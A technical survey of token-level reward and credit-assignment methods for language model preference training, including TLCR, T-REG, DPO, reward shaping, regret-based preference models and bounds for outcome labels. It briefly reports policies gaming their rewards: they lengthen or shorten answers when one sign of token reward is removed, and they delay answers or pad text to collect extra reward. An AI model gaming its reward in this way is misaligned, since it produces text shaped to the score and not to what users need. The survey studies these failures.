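A TCRM's output is an average over the continuations in its training data. In a preference pair, "5" and "6" each occur once, so the model outputs 0.8 after "It is", which gives advantages of 1.0 for "5" and −1.0 for "6". A policy that writes "5" three-quarters of the time would have an expected score of 1.3, so its actual advantages would be 0.5 and −1.5. The TCRM gets the signs right in this case, but with more than two candidates, a middling token can move from above the average to below it as the policy improves.

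Even on the training distribution, the predictions are only approximately calibrated. If the output were a true expected value, it would be uncorrelated with the remaining error, which is the final score minus the current output. Nikulkov found a positive correlation, meaning that when the output is high, the final score tends to be even higher. This suggests that the model reacts too weakly to the text it has read. The errors shrank toward the end of the response.

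Nikulkov also found that the outputs were too low for preferred responses and too high for rejected ones, especially near the start. Even perfect predictions would show this pattern. For example, the output after "It is" should be 0.8 in both responses, which is too low for the one that ends in "5" and too high for the one that ends in "6".

Even a perfectly trained TCRM would estimate the expected outcome of a prefix, not the prefix's own quality. A polite opening that is common in better responses predicts a higher final score, so the TCRM would give it positive credit, as summed token scores do, even though deleting it might leave the response just as good.

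## Making a label for each token by rewriting the rejected response

A label for a whole response doesn't show whether a particular part, such as a polite opening, mattered. Another group of methods adds that information to the labels, so less of it has to be inferred through the loss.

People can label parts of a response directly. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asked workers to mark the irrelevant and false parts of answers to factual questions. QA-Feedback, used in the Q-RM experiments, comes from this work. Marking the errors in one answer took about six minutes and cost $1.65, the same as comparing four answers to the same question. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, also found that marking added little time. Their annotators took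 419 seconds to compare two long answers and 455 seconds when they also marked what they liked and disliked.

Disagreement between annotators is a bigger problem than the time annotation takes. Wu and colleagues' workers seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, so the reward models predicted only whether a sentence or part of a sentence contained an error. CH-Wang and colleagues found negligible agreement on exact spans, partly because each annotator marked only some of the faults. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) reports a manual check of 108 human annotations in one task, which found 49 correct and 31 plainly incorrect.

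In Wu and colleagues' final test of 200 questions, people preferred the policy trained on marked errors 61 times and the policy trained on preferences 49 times. That difference could be due to chance, although the first policy also made fewer factual errors. Existing preference datasets don't have errors marked, and marking them in 45,000 rejected responses would cost about $74,000 at $1.65 per response. Several groups have therefore used a language model to make the labels.

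### Labels from edit distance

Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *TLCR*, label the tokens of a preference pair in three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads the prompt and both responses, works out why people preferred one of them, and rewrites the rejected response with as few changes as possible.
2. A program computes the Levenshtein distance between the rejected response and the rewrite, which is the smallest number of additions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other.
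3. Tokens that the rewrite deletes or replaces get a negative label in the rejected response. Tokens that it adds or puts in their place get a positive label in the rewrite. All other tokens are neutral.

The preferred response only guides GPT-4's rewrite and gets no token labels. Comparing it directly with the rejected response would mark almost every token as different, because two independent answers usually share few phrases.

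A discriminator, here a language model that outputs one probability per token, then learns to predict the labels. Write $D_t$ for its probability that token $t$ is positive, and $c_t$ for the label, which is 1 for positive, 0 for negative and 0.5 for neutral. The loss is binary cross-entropy, as in Director, and the gradient with respect to the raw output $o_t$, where $D_t=\sigma(o_t)$, has the same form:

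$$L_t=-c_t\log D_t-(1-c_t)\log(1-D_t),\qquad \frac{\partial L_t}{\partial o_t}=D_t-c_t$$

If every output starts at 0.5, the gradient is −0.5 at a positive token, 0.5 at a negative one and 0 at a neutral one. Each token has its own prediction error, which is not the case with the Bradley-Terry loss.

For the rejected response "It is 6", GPT-4 only has to change "6" to "5". The label is then negative for "6" in the rejected response, positive for "5" in the rewrite, and neutral for "It" and "is". The advantage over a response-level label is clearer when the text continues after the mistake, as when the rejected response is "It is 6, of course" and the rewrite is "It is 5, of course". The last column shows what summed token scores and a Bradley-Terry loss would do with these two texts.

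| Token | Label from the edit | Best output | Push from a response-level label |
|---|---|---|---|
| It, is | neutral | 0.5 | none, because the pushes cancel |
| 6 | negative | 0 | down |
| of course, after "6" | neutral | 0.5 | down, as hard as "6" |
| 5 | positive | 1 | up |
| of course, after "5" | neutral | 0.5 | up, as hard as "5" |

With the edit labels, one pair is enough to separate the number from the words that follow it. The neutral label keeps "of course" in the loss, so if the output there drifted to 0.8, the gradient would be 0.3 and training would pull it back toward 0.5.

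### Confidence as a reward

For PPO, Yoon and colleagues turn the discriminator's output into a reward between −1 and 1:

$$r_t=2D_t-1$$

They describe this as a measure of how strongly a token is preferred, but the loss gives it a more specific meaning. Suppose that in a given context the editor makes a token positive with frequency $P_+$, negative with frequency $P_-$ and leaves it alone otherwise. The output that minimises the loss is $P_++0.5\,(1-P_+-P_-)$, and the reward is then $P_+-P_-$. If GPT-4 replaces "6" in seven cases out of ten and keeps it in the other three, the reward is −0.7. The reward measures how reliably GPT-4 changes the token, not how much harm the token does, so a spelling mistake and a dangerous falsehood both get a reward of −1 if GPT-4 always corrects both.

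The experiments used a public set of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, with Llama-2-7B as both the policy and the discriminator. "Fixed" rewards are the discriminator's prediction rounded to +1, −1 or 0, with 0 for any token where its confidence is below 0.6. FIGA is an earlier method that also uses fixed token rewards. The scores are from MT-Bench, averaged over three training runs.

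| Method | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation only (starting policy) | 3.90 |
| PPO, response-level reward from GPT-4's rewrites | 4.21 |
| DPO | 4.33 |
| FIGA | 4.35 |
| PPO, response-level reward from the original pairs | 4.68 |
| TLCR, fixed rewards | 4.89 |
| TLCR, continuous rewards | 5.04 |

The second row shows a control, an ordinary reward model trained to prefer GPT-4's rewrite to the rejected response. It does worse than the same kind of model trained on the original pairs, so GPT-4's text alone can't explain the gain from token labels.

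Continuous rewards led fixed rewards by 0.15, a small margin on a benchmark of 80 questions. But on the 805 questions of AlpacaEval, GPT-4 preferred the continuous version's answers 60.8% of the time, well outside sampling error. TLCR also scored higher with continuous rewards than with fixed ones (4.13 against 3.04) when an ordinary response-level reward model rated the answers. The policy that PPO had trained on that reward model scored 4.28. Fixed rewards probably magnify the discriminator's least certain predictions, since an output of 0.61 becomes a reward of +1 under the fixed scheme and 0.22 under the continuous one.

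GPT-4 both made the labels and judged the benchmarks, which may favour TLCR. Five people also chose the best of four answers to each of 100 prompts. TLCR with continuous rewards got 45% of their votes, compared with 25% for an even split.

The method needed both positive and negative rewards. When Yoon and colleagues removed the negative rewards, the policy learned to write longer answers because they contained more positive tokens. When they removed the positive rewards, it learned to write shorter answers because they contained fewer negative tokens. In both cases the policy drifted far from the starting model.

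### Minimal edits with a Bradley-Terry loss

*Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024, a different group from GenARM's) also starts from minimal edits. It gives Anthropic's Claude-2 only the rejected response and a request to make it more helpful with minimal changes. The human label therefore determines which response gets edited, and all the information about what was wrong with it comes from Claude-2.

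The reward model is trained on the rewrite and the original as a new preference pair, not on token labels derived from the edits. The loss is nearly the same as Yang and colleagues' Bradley-Terry loss on average token scores. If the two texts have the same length and every unchanged token scores the same in both, the unchanged tokens' scores cancel and the loss depends only on the edited tokens.

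The loss doesn't enforce the second condition. In "It is 5, of course", the words "of course" again get as strong a push as "5". The method doesn't use the fact that Claude-2 left those words unchanged, whereas TLCR's neutral labels do use this kind of information. If the rewrite is longer than the original, the pushes on their shared opening don't cancel either. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that their loss distributes the reward correctly.

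They trained LLaMA-7B in AlpacaFarm, which simulates the preference-training pipeline. They then used Claude to compare the policy's answers with those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model.

| Training data for the reward model | Unit of reward | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original preference pairs | Response | 46.5 |
| Edited pairs | Response | 51.2 |
| Edited pairs | Token | 51.6 |

Each figure has an error of 1.8 points, so the token scores made no measurable difference to quality, but they halved the time PPO needed, from four hours to two. Nearly all the reported 5.1-point gain came from the edited pairs. Some of that gain may reflect differences in set-up, because the first row comes from the original AlpacaFarm paper.

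This conflicts with TLCR, where edited pairs with a response-level reward did worse than the original ones. The size of the edits may explain the conflict. Claude-2 often did more than fix errors. In one published example, its rewrite of an explanation of machine learning is about one and a half times as long as the original. The two responses in such a pair are easy to tell apart, partly by length. If GPT-4 kept closer to the rejected response, the responses in its pairs would be more alike, and the ordinary loss produces weak gradients for such pairs.

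The same doubt applies to the reward model's accuracy, which rose from 58.2% to 85.2% with the edited data. Xu and colleagues don't say whether the test pairs were edited too. If they were, the model may have learned to recognise Claude-2's additions.

### Contrasting two prompts

T-REG, from Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T-REG*, gets token rewards from the idea of a rewrite without producing one. The language model receives the original answer with an instruction to rewrite it so that it is more helpful, correct, coherent and concise. A second prompt asks for a worse answer. Under each prompt, the model reads the original answer again as if it were the rewrite, and the method records the probability of every token. With $a_t$ for the probability under the "better" prompt and $b_t$ for the probability under the "worse" one, the token's reward is

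$$\hat r_t=\sigma\Big(\log\frac{a_t}{b_t}\Big)-0.5=\frac{a_t}{a_t+b_t}-0.5$$

Suppose that after "It is", the token "6" has a probability of 0.1 under the better prompt and 0.4 under the worse one. Its reward is −0.3. A token that is equally likely under both gets 0. The method scores a whole answer with two passes through the reference model, so it doesn't require a stronger model.

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) offers some support for contrasting prompts. Adding a fact about a user to the prompt of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model changed the model's probabilities mainly on tokens related to that fact. This support is limited because "better" and "worse" are much vaguer than a fact such as a user's preferred time of day.

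Zhou and colleagues don't trust these rewards enough to train on them alone. They add them to DPO as a second loss:

$$L=L_{\text{DPO}}-\alpha\,(1-p)\sum_{t}\beta\,\hat r_t\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

The sum covers the tokens of both responses. The factor $1-p$ is DPO's prediction error, which training treats here as a constant, so the second loss fades for pairs that the policy already ranks correctly. Adding the two gradients for a token's log probability gives

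$$-\beta(1-p)(1+\alpha\hat r_t)\ \text{ in the preferred response},\qquad \beta(1-p)(1-\alpha\hat r_t)\ \text{ in the rejected response}$$

These weights are the same as in TGDPO, except that the rewards come from prompts instead of an earlier DPO run. Zhou and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ up to 0.5, and $\hat r_t$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the weights lie between 0.75 and 1.25. The "6" in the rejected response gets at most 1.15 times the usual downward push. As in TGDPO, a wrong token in a preferred response still gets an upward push.

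The table gives win rates in percent. Those for AlpacaEval 2 are corrected for length.

| Method | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | Gemma-2-9B, AlpacaEval 2 | Gemma-2-9B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.0 | 35.9 | 68.9 | 58.6 |
| DPO with T-REG | 50.8 | 40.3 | 70.3 | 60.2 |
| SimPO | 52.5 | 33.1 | 73.5 | 63.0 |
| SimPO with T-REG | 53.8 | 34.4 | 74.5 | 64.2 |
| RTO | 49.2 | 37.6 | 67.6 | 63.1 |

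The largest gains, 3.8 and 4.4 points, both come from adding T-REG to DPO on Llama. The other gains are between 1.0 and 1.6 points.

One ablation replaced the prompt-based rewards with token rewards from DPO. On Llama, this version scored 49.8% on AlpacaEval 2, nearly as good as the prompt-based version, but only 36.9% on Arena-Hard. So the source of the token rewards seems to matter for difficult requests but hardly at all for general ones. Zhou and colleagues offer three coloured examples as direct evidence about single tokens, and they name the lack of a quantitative test as a limitation.

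### A repair is not a diagnosis

An edit records one way to make a text acceptable, which may not show where the text went wrong. For example, a minimal repair of the rejected response "2+3 is 6, and twice that is 12" changes the numbers to 5 and 10, so edit distance labels both "6" and "12" negative. But 12 is twice 6, so the second number only carries the first mistake forward. In PPO, the value network can learn to predict the second penalty and cancel it. But the penalty is a false alarm for a person using the scores to find the error, or a system using them for guided decoding.

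One remedy is to start with a good text and make it worse. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) describes using a language model to change a response that follows a stated rule as little as possible so that it breaks the rule. The reason for the failure is known in advance, although a language model still has to mark the responsible words. Huang, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift*, train on summaries with deliberately inserted factual errors, so the inserted tokens can be labelled without further judgement. Inserted errors may differ from those a policy makes itself, but the training generalised to 11 other summarisation datasets. Otherwise similar training that labelled each whole summary as correct or corrupted didn't give the same benefit.

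People can also identify the fault and let a model fix it. In *EnGRICH* (2026), the editing prompt tells the model to change only what a written critique calls for. CH-Wang and colleagues had a model fix one disliked span at a time, which turned 277 marked responses into 1,303 pairs of consecutive versions. In human comparisons, the policy trained on these pairs had an Elo rating of 1634, against 1465 for one trained on ordinary comparisons. Pairing each original with its final rewrite gave 1612, so most of the gain didn't require small steps. CH-Wang and colleagues also doubt that every step is an improvement, because a half-edited text can be inconsistent. DPO sometimes failed completely on the stepwise pairs.

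In *Text2Grad* (2025), a language model critiques the response and labels spans of it as positive, neutral or negative, without rewriting it. This avoids treating a word as an error just because a rewrite changed it, but it also removes the check that the proposed change improves the response.

### Missing text

If a response leaves out a necessary warning, the rewrite adds it. TLCR labels the added tokens positive but leaves every token of the rejected response neutral. The policy can still learn to include the warning if it sometimes writes it and receives the positive rewards. PPO's value network then learns to predict those rewards, so leaving the warning out produces a negative advantage. A policy that never writes the warning gets no signal to add it. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring missing information only for the whole answer.

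The discriminator in *Rubrics to Tokens* has no such provision. Under the rule that a response must start with "My Answer:", it gave those words high relevance scores when they were present. When a response began with "Answer:" instead, every token scored low, so the discriminator identified no token to penalize.

*P2TPO* (Zu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses omissions explicitly. The policy transcribes images of document pages, and a correct transcript is available, so a program can find the errors by edit distance without an editing model. If the policy skips a whole table or paragraph, the penalty goes to the existing tokens at the boundary where it should have been. This correction also penalises elements that all the sampled transcripts get equally wrong. Concentrating credit on the tokens marked by edit distance improved results on 11 of 13 test sets with the correction, but on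 only 2 without it.

Another way to place the blame is to compare predictions. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, replay a response through the policy twice, with and without the information that an automatic checker uses, such as one rule from the prompt. The distance $q_t$ between the two next-token distributions sets the token's weight:

$$w_t=(1-\beta)+\beta\,\frac{q_t}{\bar q}$$

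where $\bar q$ is the average distance over the response and $\beta$ is the share of the credit that follows relevance. Because the method compares whole distributions, it should be able to locate an omission. With the rule in view, the policy expects "My" at the start, and without it, it doesn't, so the first position gets a large weight even though "My" never appears. On writing database queries, the method raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 71.6% to 73.2%, compared with the same training with even weights.

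### The quality of the labels

A discriminator trained on GPT-4's edits learns GPT-4's judgment of what makes a response better, including its errors. TLCR's discriminator agreed with GPT-4's labels on 81.4% of test tokens. No person checked those labels, though Yoon and colleagues describe this as alignment with human preferences. They also don't report how many tokens were neutral. Minimal edits leave most tokens unchanged, so a model that always predicted "neutral" might also score well.

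*Rubrics to Tokens* gives a more informative test because it varies only the labels used in training. The table shows, for two benchmarks, the percentage of prompts on which a 4-billion-parameter policy followed every instruction.

| Token weights | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 70.4 | 33.0 |
| Equal | 83.0 | 33.0 |
| From labels made with a simple prompt | 85.0 | 31.0 |
| From labels made with a detailed scheme | 85.2 | 34.7 |

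Labels from the simple prompt helped on one benchmark but did worse than equal weights on the other. The detailed scheme beat equal weights on both, which suggests that the labelling model's instructions matter as well as its ability.

Huang and colleagues also trained models on randomly assigned token labels. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B then wrote much less factual summaries than they did when trained on the real labels, but Qwen3-8B still improved on its starting point. A gain after training is therefore weak evidence that the token labels were right, unless the same model fails to improve when trained on wrong ones.

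## What a preference between two responses can fix about a single token

Most of the methods above learn from comparisons of whole responses, yet they can give the same token quite different scores. Even unlimited data would remove only part of this disagreement, because a comparison of two whole responses depends only on their total scores.

### Moving reward between tokens

Write $s_t$ for the prefix before token $t$ and $r_t$ for the token's reward. Choose any function $\Phi$ that gives each prefix a number, and change every reward to

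$$r'_t=r_t+\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

Each token gains the number for the new prefix and loses the number for the old one. Over a response of $T$ tokens, the intermediate numbers cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r'_t=\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t+\Phi(s_{T+1})-\Phi(s_1)$$

Here $s_1$ is the prompt and $s_{T+1}$ is the finished response. If $\Phi$ is zero for every finished response, the total changes only by $-\Phi(s_1)$. Both responses in a pair have the same prompt, so this term cancels too, and every predicted preference stays the same. Changing the token rewards in this way is called reward shaping. Rafailov and colleagues cite a 1999 proof that it also leaves the best policy unchanged.

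Suppose the total reward is 1 for "It is 5, of course" and −1 for "It is 6, of course". The table shows three ways to split the reward of the first response. In the second response, the rewards have the opposite sign.

| Split | It | is | 5 | , | of | course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the number | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On the last word | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Spread evenly | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

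All three give the label a probability of $\sigma(2)=0.88$. The reward moves from the number to the last word if $\Phi$ is −1 for unfinished prefixes that contain "5", 1 for those that contain "6", and 0 for all others.

In text, this freedom has almost no limit. Each prefix has only one history, so the running total of any set of changes to the token rewards is a function of the prefix and can serve as $\Phi$. Unlimited comparisons would therefore fix the total for each response, up to a constant for the prompt, but would not constrain how that total builds up across tokens. The short pair "It is 5" and "It is 6" is a special case. Both responses end at the number, so no later token can absorb the difference, and the gap between the rewards for "5" and "6" is fixed. Their individual rewards are not fixed, because adding 10 to "is" and subtracting 10 from both numbers changes no preference.

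A token's advantage, however, is the same in every split. Shaping lowers the Q-value of each candidate token and the value of the prefix before it by the same amount, $\Phi(s_t)$, so the difference between them doesn't change. If a policy writes "5" three-quarters of the time and always finishes with "of course", the advantages are 0.5 for "5" and −1.5 for "6" in all three splits. Given a policy that writes the rest of the response, enough comparisons can therefore determine what a token contributes to the expected result, but not the token's own reward.

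### What selects a split in each method

When token scores are summed, the loss is the same for all three splits. If every token had its own independent score, starting at zero, gradient descent would arrive at the even spread, because it adjusts the scores of all the tokens after the first difference equally. In a real network, the tokens share parameters, so which of them end up with high scores depends on the other training pairs.

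The aggregation rule can also favour some splits. A soft maximum depends on how concentrated the reward is, but it gives the same result whether all the reward is on "5" or on "course". In a sum with unequal weights, as in Se-DPO, the intermediate terms no longer cancel, so the split affects the loss. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that DPO's log ratios are only one of many equivalent splits, and adopt them as a convention that anyone can reproduce from the same policy and reference model.

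Other methods impose a condition at every prefix. Shaping leaves one free number per prefix, so one condition per prefix is enough to remove the freedom. With $r(v)$ for the score of candidate $v$, the conditions are:

- In GenARM, $\sum_v e^{r(v)}=1$, because the scores are log probabilities.
- In DPO, $\sum_v \pi_{\text{ref}}(v)\,e^{r(v)/\beta}=1$, because the scores are scaled log ratios to the reference model.
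- In TCRM, $\sum_v \mu(v)\,r(v)=0$, where $\mu(v)$ is how often $v$ follows the prefix in the training distribution. This holds for the token credits if the model predicts the expected final score exactly.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that any token reward has an equivalent in DPO's form. That equivalent is also unique. Suppose two rewards meet DPO's condition and predict the same preferences, so that they differ only by shaping with some $\Phi$. At a prefix $s$ where every possible next token ends the response, shaping subtracts $\Phi(s)$ from every candidate's score, which multiplies the sum in DPO's condition by $e^{-\Phi(s)/\beta}$. The sum must equal 1 for both rewards, so $\Phi(s)=0$. The same reasoning then applies one token at a time back to the prompt. The argument also works for the other two conditions.

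The result requires complete responses to the same prompt, with a maximum length. The reference model and $\beta$ must stay fixed, and every token must have a positive probability. Most importantly, the preferences must follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and cover every possible response. A real dataset covers very few possible responses, so two DPO runs on the same pairs can still produce different log ratios.

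A unique split also may not be the right one, because it can depend on the reference model even when the annotators' preferences stay the same. Suppose the reference model is practically certain of every word in the example except the number, and $\beta=1$. If it gives "5" a probability of 0.75, the log ratios are 0.24 for "5" and −1.76 for "6". If it gives both numbers a probability of 0.5, the same preferences lead to log ratios of 0.57 and −1.43.

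Q-RM has no such condition because it drops the normalising term. Rafailov and colleagues point out that adding the same number to all the logits at a prefix leaves the policy unchanged but implies different Q-values and rewards. Q-RM's logits therefore contain an offset at each prefix that the preferences alone don't determine, because it also depends on the network and its training. TLCR avoids the problem by giving every token its own target, taken from GPT-4's edits.

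The table compares the methods. Its last column describes tokens that come before the first difference between two responses.

| Method | What a token's score approximates | Head outputs that get a gradient | Shared opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues' scores | Reward, with no fixed split | The one output at each token | Pushes cancel under a sum, but under an average only if lengths are equal |
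| Director | Q-value: the chance that the text is acceptable | The realised token's | Moves toward the share of acceptable continuations |
| FaRMA | Q-value if the best continuation follows | The realised token's | Moves toward the best score one token later |
| GenARM | Advantage, with a soft maximum as the value and no reference model | All, through the softmax | Pushes cancel |
| DPO | The same kind of advantage, relative to the reference model | All, through the softmax | Pushes cancel |
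| Q-RM | Q-value according to its authors, but the loss fits a reward at least as well | The realised token's | Pushes cancel if lengths are equal |
| TCRM | Value, with differences between outputs as advantages | The one output at each token | Moves toward the mean of the final scores |
| TLCR | How reliably GPT-4 changes the token | The one output at each token | Moves toward neutral if the edit leaves it alone |

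When reinforcement learning adds up token scores, it matters whether those scores are advantages or Q-values. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that a policy that maximises the total advantage, measured for any fixed policy, also maximises the original reward. Maximising total Q-values can produce a policy that falls short by a third of the largest possible reward. In text, the advantage is the original reward after shaping, with the value of each prefix as $\Phi$. The Q-value doesn't subtract the old prefix's value. If a prefix has a 75% chance of leading to a right answer, every token that keeps the chance at 75% therefore earns 0.75, and the policy does best by putting off its answer.

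### Total reward or regret

So far, people are assumed to prefer the response with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, dispute this assumption for segments cut from a longer run. They propose that people judge regret, meaning how far the choices in a segment fall short of the best ones:

$$\text{regret}=\sum_t\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

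$V^*$ and $Q^*$ are the value and Q-value under the optimal policy, and $a_t$ is the choice made at step $t$. Regret is therefore minus the sum of the optimal advantages. In one of the paper's examples, one car is speeding toward a wall but hasn't hit it yet, while another escapes a crash with a scrape. The first car has lost no reward so far, so a model based on total reward ranks it higher, whereas a model based on regret ranks the second car higher.

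Knox and colleagues collected human preferences in a grid-world driving task. Regret predicted these preferences better than total reward did, and reward functions learned with the regret model led to better policies. The researchers also prove that unlimited preferences based on regret identify a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one, while preferences based on total reward sometimes don't, for example when segments have only one step.

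The regret model assumes that people recognise the best choice when they see it. Knox and colleagues expect this to be less true where people lack expertise. *SP3O* (2026) objects that labellers would also have to know how the environment responds to each action, and proposes a model between the two. For text, the environment is simple because each token is just added to the prefix, but knowing the best way to finish a difficult proof is much harder.

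The two models agree on complete responses to the same prompt, because the intermediate values cancel and regret equals $V^*$ of the prompt minus the total reward. Ordinary preference labels therefore cannot show which model is right, however many are collected, but comparisons of unfinished text could. If the only reward is 1 for a final "5", the openings "It is" and "I refuse" both have a total reward of 0, so the total-reward model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. Their regrets are 0 and 1, so the regret model gives "It is" a 73% chance.

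The models also lead to different interpretations of a token score. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2023) shows that if preferences express regret, the usual loss learns the optimal advantage. The best policy then picks the highest-scoring token, so reinforcement learning is unnecessary. Using the score as a reward is still harmless if the best candidate at every prefix scores exactly 0, as it does with the true optimal advantage. This condition also selects one split, and DPO's condition approaches it as $\beta$ approaches 0.

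Learned scores won't meet the condition exactly. Knox and colleagues found that the harm this causes depends on loops, where an agent can return to an earlier state and collect the same reward again. A text never returns to an earlier prefix, but if the best candidate usually scores above 0, a policy can collect extra reward by writing more.

Contrastive preference learning, a 2023 method, builds on the regret model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) explains that the method learns a policy directly from preferences, so it doesn't have to recompute optimal values every time the reward estimate changes. Like the token-level derivation of DPO, it replaces optimal advantages with scaled log probabilities. GenARM's loss has the same form, although Xu and colleagues start from a reward for the whole response.

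A token's optimal advantage doesn't reliably show whether the token is a mistake. Take the response "It is 6. No, it is 5", and suppose only the final answer counts. The "6" has an optimal advantage of 0 because the best policy can still correct it. For a policy that seldom corrects itself, the same token has a negative advantage. A person marking mistakes would mark the "6" in both cases.

The regret reading also applies to whole turns in a conversation. Developers often train a policy to maximise the score of its next response without counting later turns. Knox and colleagues note that this is short-sighted if the score is a reward, but not if it is an optimal advantage, which already includes the response's effect on the rest of the conversation.

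### How much weaker are labels on whole outcomes?

Even if comparisons can't identify single rewards, they might still be enough to train a good policy. Jia and colleagues study a fixed dataset of $n$ runs, each with $H$ steps and a label for the total reward. They fit step rewards whose sums match the labels as closely as possible, then use those rewards as if someone had observed them. With probability $1-\delta$, the error in a policy's estimated average reward is at most a constant times

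$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, one of which must be the true one. The coverage coefficient $C$ is the largest ratio between how often the policy takes an action in some state and how often the dataset contains it.

Learning from step labels depends on the same coefficient, so using outcome labels instead worsens the bound by at most a factor polynomial in $H$. A similar bound holds for Bradley-Terry preferences and for DPO, with an additional factor of $Ve^{2V}$, where $V$ bounds the size of the total reward. At $V=5$, the exponential part alone is about 22,000. When two totals are far apart, the better response almost always wins, so the label carries little information about the size of the gap.

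The assumption about coverage is much harder to meet in text. Jia and colleagues concede that for token-level DPO, $C$ is essentially a ratio between the probabilities of entire responses, because the last prefix contains the whole response. If a policy is twice as likely as the model that generated the data to choose each of 20 tokens, $C$ is at least $2^{20}$, or about a million. The theorem therefore gives little information about how many labels a language model needs. The guarantee for token labels weakens too, so this isn't evidence that outcome labels are worse.

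The bound also applies to a policy's average reward, not the reward of any one step, and errors with opposite signs can cancel within a run. In many control problems, different histories lead to the same state, which limits the size of these hidden errors. In text, different histories never lead to the same state, so a good estimate of the total is compatible with any of the splits in the earlier table.

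Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, measure more exactly how much extra data outcome labels require when rewards are between 0 and 1 per step. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best total reward, a learner with outcome labels needs a number of runs proportional to $H^4/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $H$ is the number of steps per run. The known lower bound with step labels is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. At these rates, making the runs ten times as long requires 10,000 times as many runs with outcome labels, compared with 1,000 times as many with step labels. Preferences have the same leading rate as numerical outcome labels, apart from constants that depend on the Bradley-Terry model.

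These results assume that the outcome is a sum. If a run succeeds only when every step succeeds, Ren and Xie prove that the number of runs needed can grow as $2^H$, where $H$ is the number of steps, even with good coverage of each step. With 20 steps, their bound requires about 262,000 runs to come within an eighth of the best success rate. The example resembles a mathematical solution in which one wrong step spoils the answer. But its data come from near-random choices. A language model that already solves many of the problems would produce far more successful runs to learn from.

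Collecting new data during training doesn't remove the problem. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) give an algorithm that needs a number of runs proportional to $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ and to a coverage coefficient, and they extend it to preferences. They also construct a two-step problem in which outcome labels require exponentially more runs than step labels as the number of reward parameters grows. In another of their examples, a learner that follows the standard pipeline, fitting a reward model first and only then deciding where to explore, can get stuck where the new data never correct the reward model.

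*The Critical Horizon (2026)* explains the limit more intuitively. With outcome labels, the only evidence that a step was wrong is that runs containing it succeed less often than runs without it. A few dozen runs are enough to detect a wrong step that lowers the chance of success from 90% to 50%, but detecting a drop from 50% to 49% takes tens of thousands.

### Testing token credit

The simplest test is to change one fact in a correct response and check whether the score falls at the changed token. A convincing version would use many responses and include harmless changes, such as synonyms, to count false alarms. Rafailov and colleagues published only a few examples for DPO. Besides the wrong salary, the log ratios also marked an invented knee injury and a mention of an iPhone that didn't belong in the summary. Nikulkov's Fibonacci test of TCRM uses one prompt, and GenARM's coloured words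 come from one pair of answers, one harmless and the other harmful.

ProcessBench is a larger test that uses errors language models made themselves. TCRM and the log-ratio model scored lower on it than the best models trained on step labels. But ProcessBench only tests whether a model can find the first wrong step, so a model can do well without finding the wrong token inside that step.

Labels on spans of text record where a person sees a fault, which may not be where the expected result fell, as the corrected "6" shows. The best score a model can be expected to reach against them is also low, because the annotators in both Wu and colleagues' and CH-Wang and colleagues' studies seldom agreed on exact spans. TLCR's agreement with GPT-4's labels only measures how well its discriminator copies GPT-4.

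Replacing a token and regenerating the rest better matches what preferences can determine. The researcher cuts the response off before the token, puts in an alternative, and has the policy finish the response many times from both the original token and the alternative. The difference in average final reward estimates the difference between the two tokens' Q-values, which is the same however the response's reward is split among its tokens. The test takes a lot of computation, since reliably distinguishing a 50% from a 60% chance of success requires almost 400 continuations of each version.

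Feng and colleagues' translation pairs are a low-compute form of this test, with only three continuations per token. So few samples make individual labels noisy, which limits the accuracy any model can reach. Even so, the model trained on ordinary pairs did clearly worse on the translation pairs than the one trained on pairs that differ in their next token.

Another check is to shuffle the scores among the tokens before training a policy, which keeps the scores' size and spread but destroys their positions. DATC passed this check, since it did better than GRPO with the original scores and worse with the shuffled ones, but the result doesn't show which tokens had the right score.
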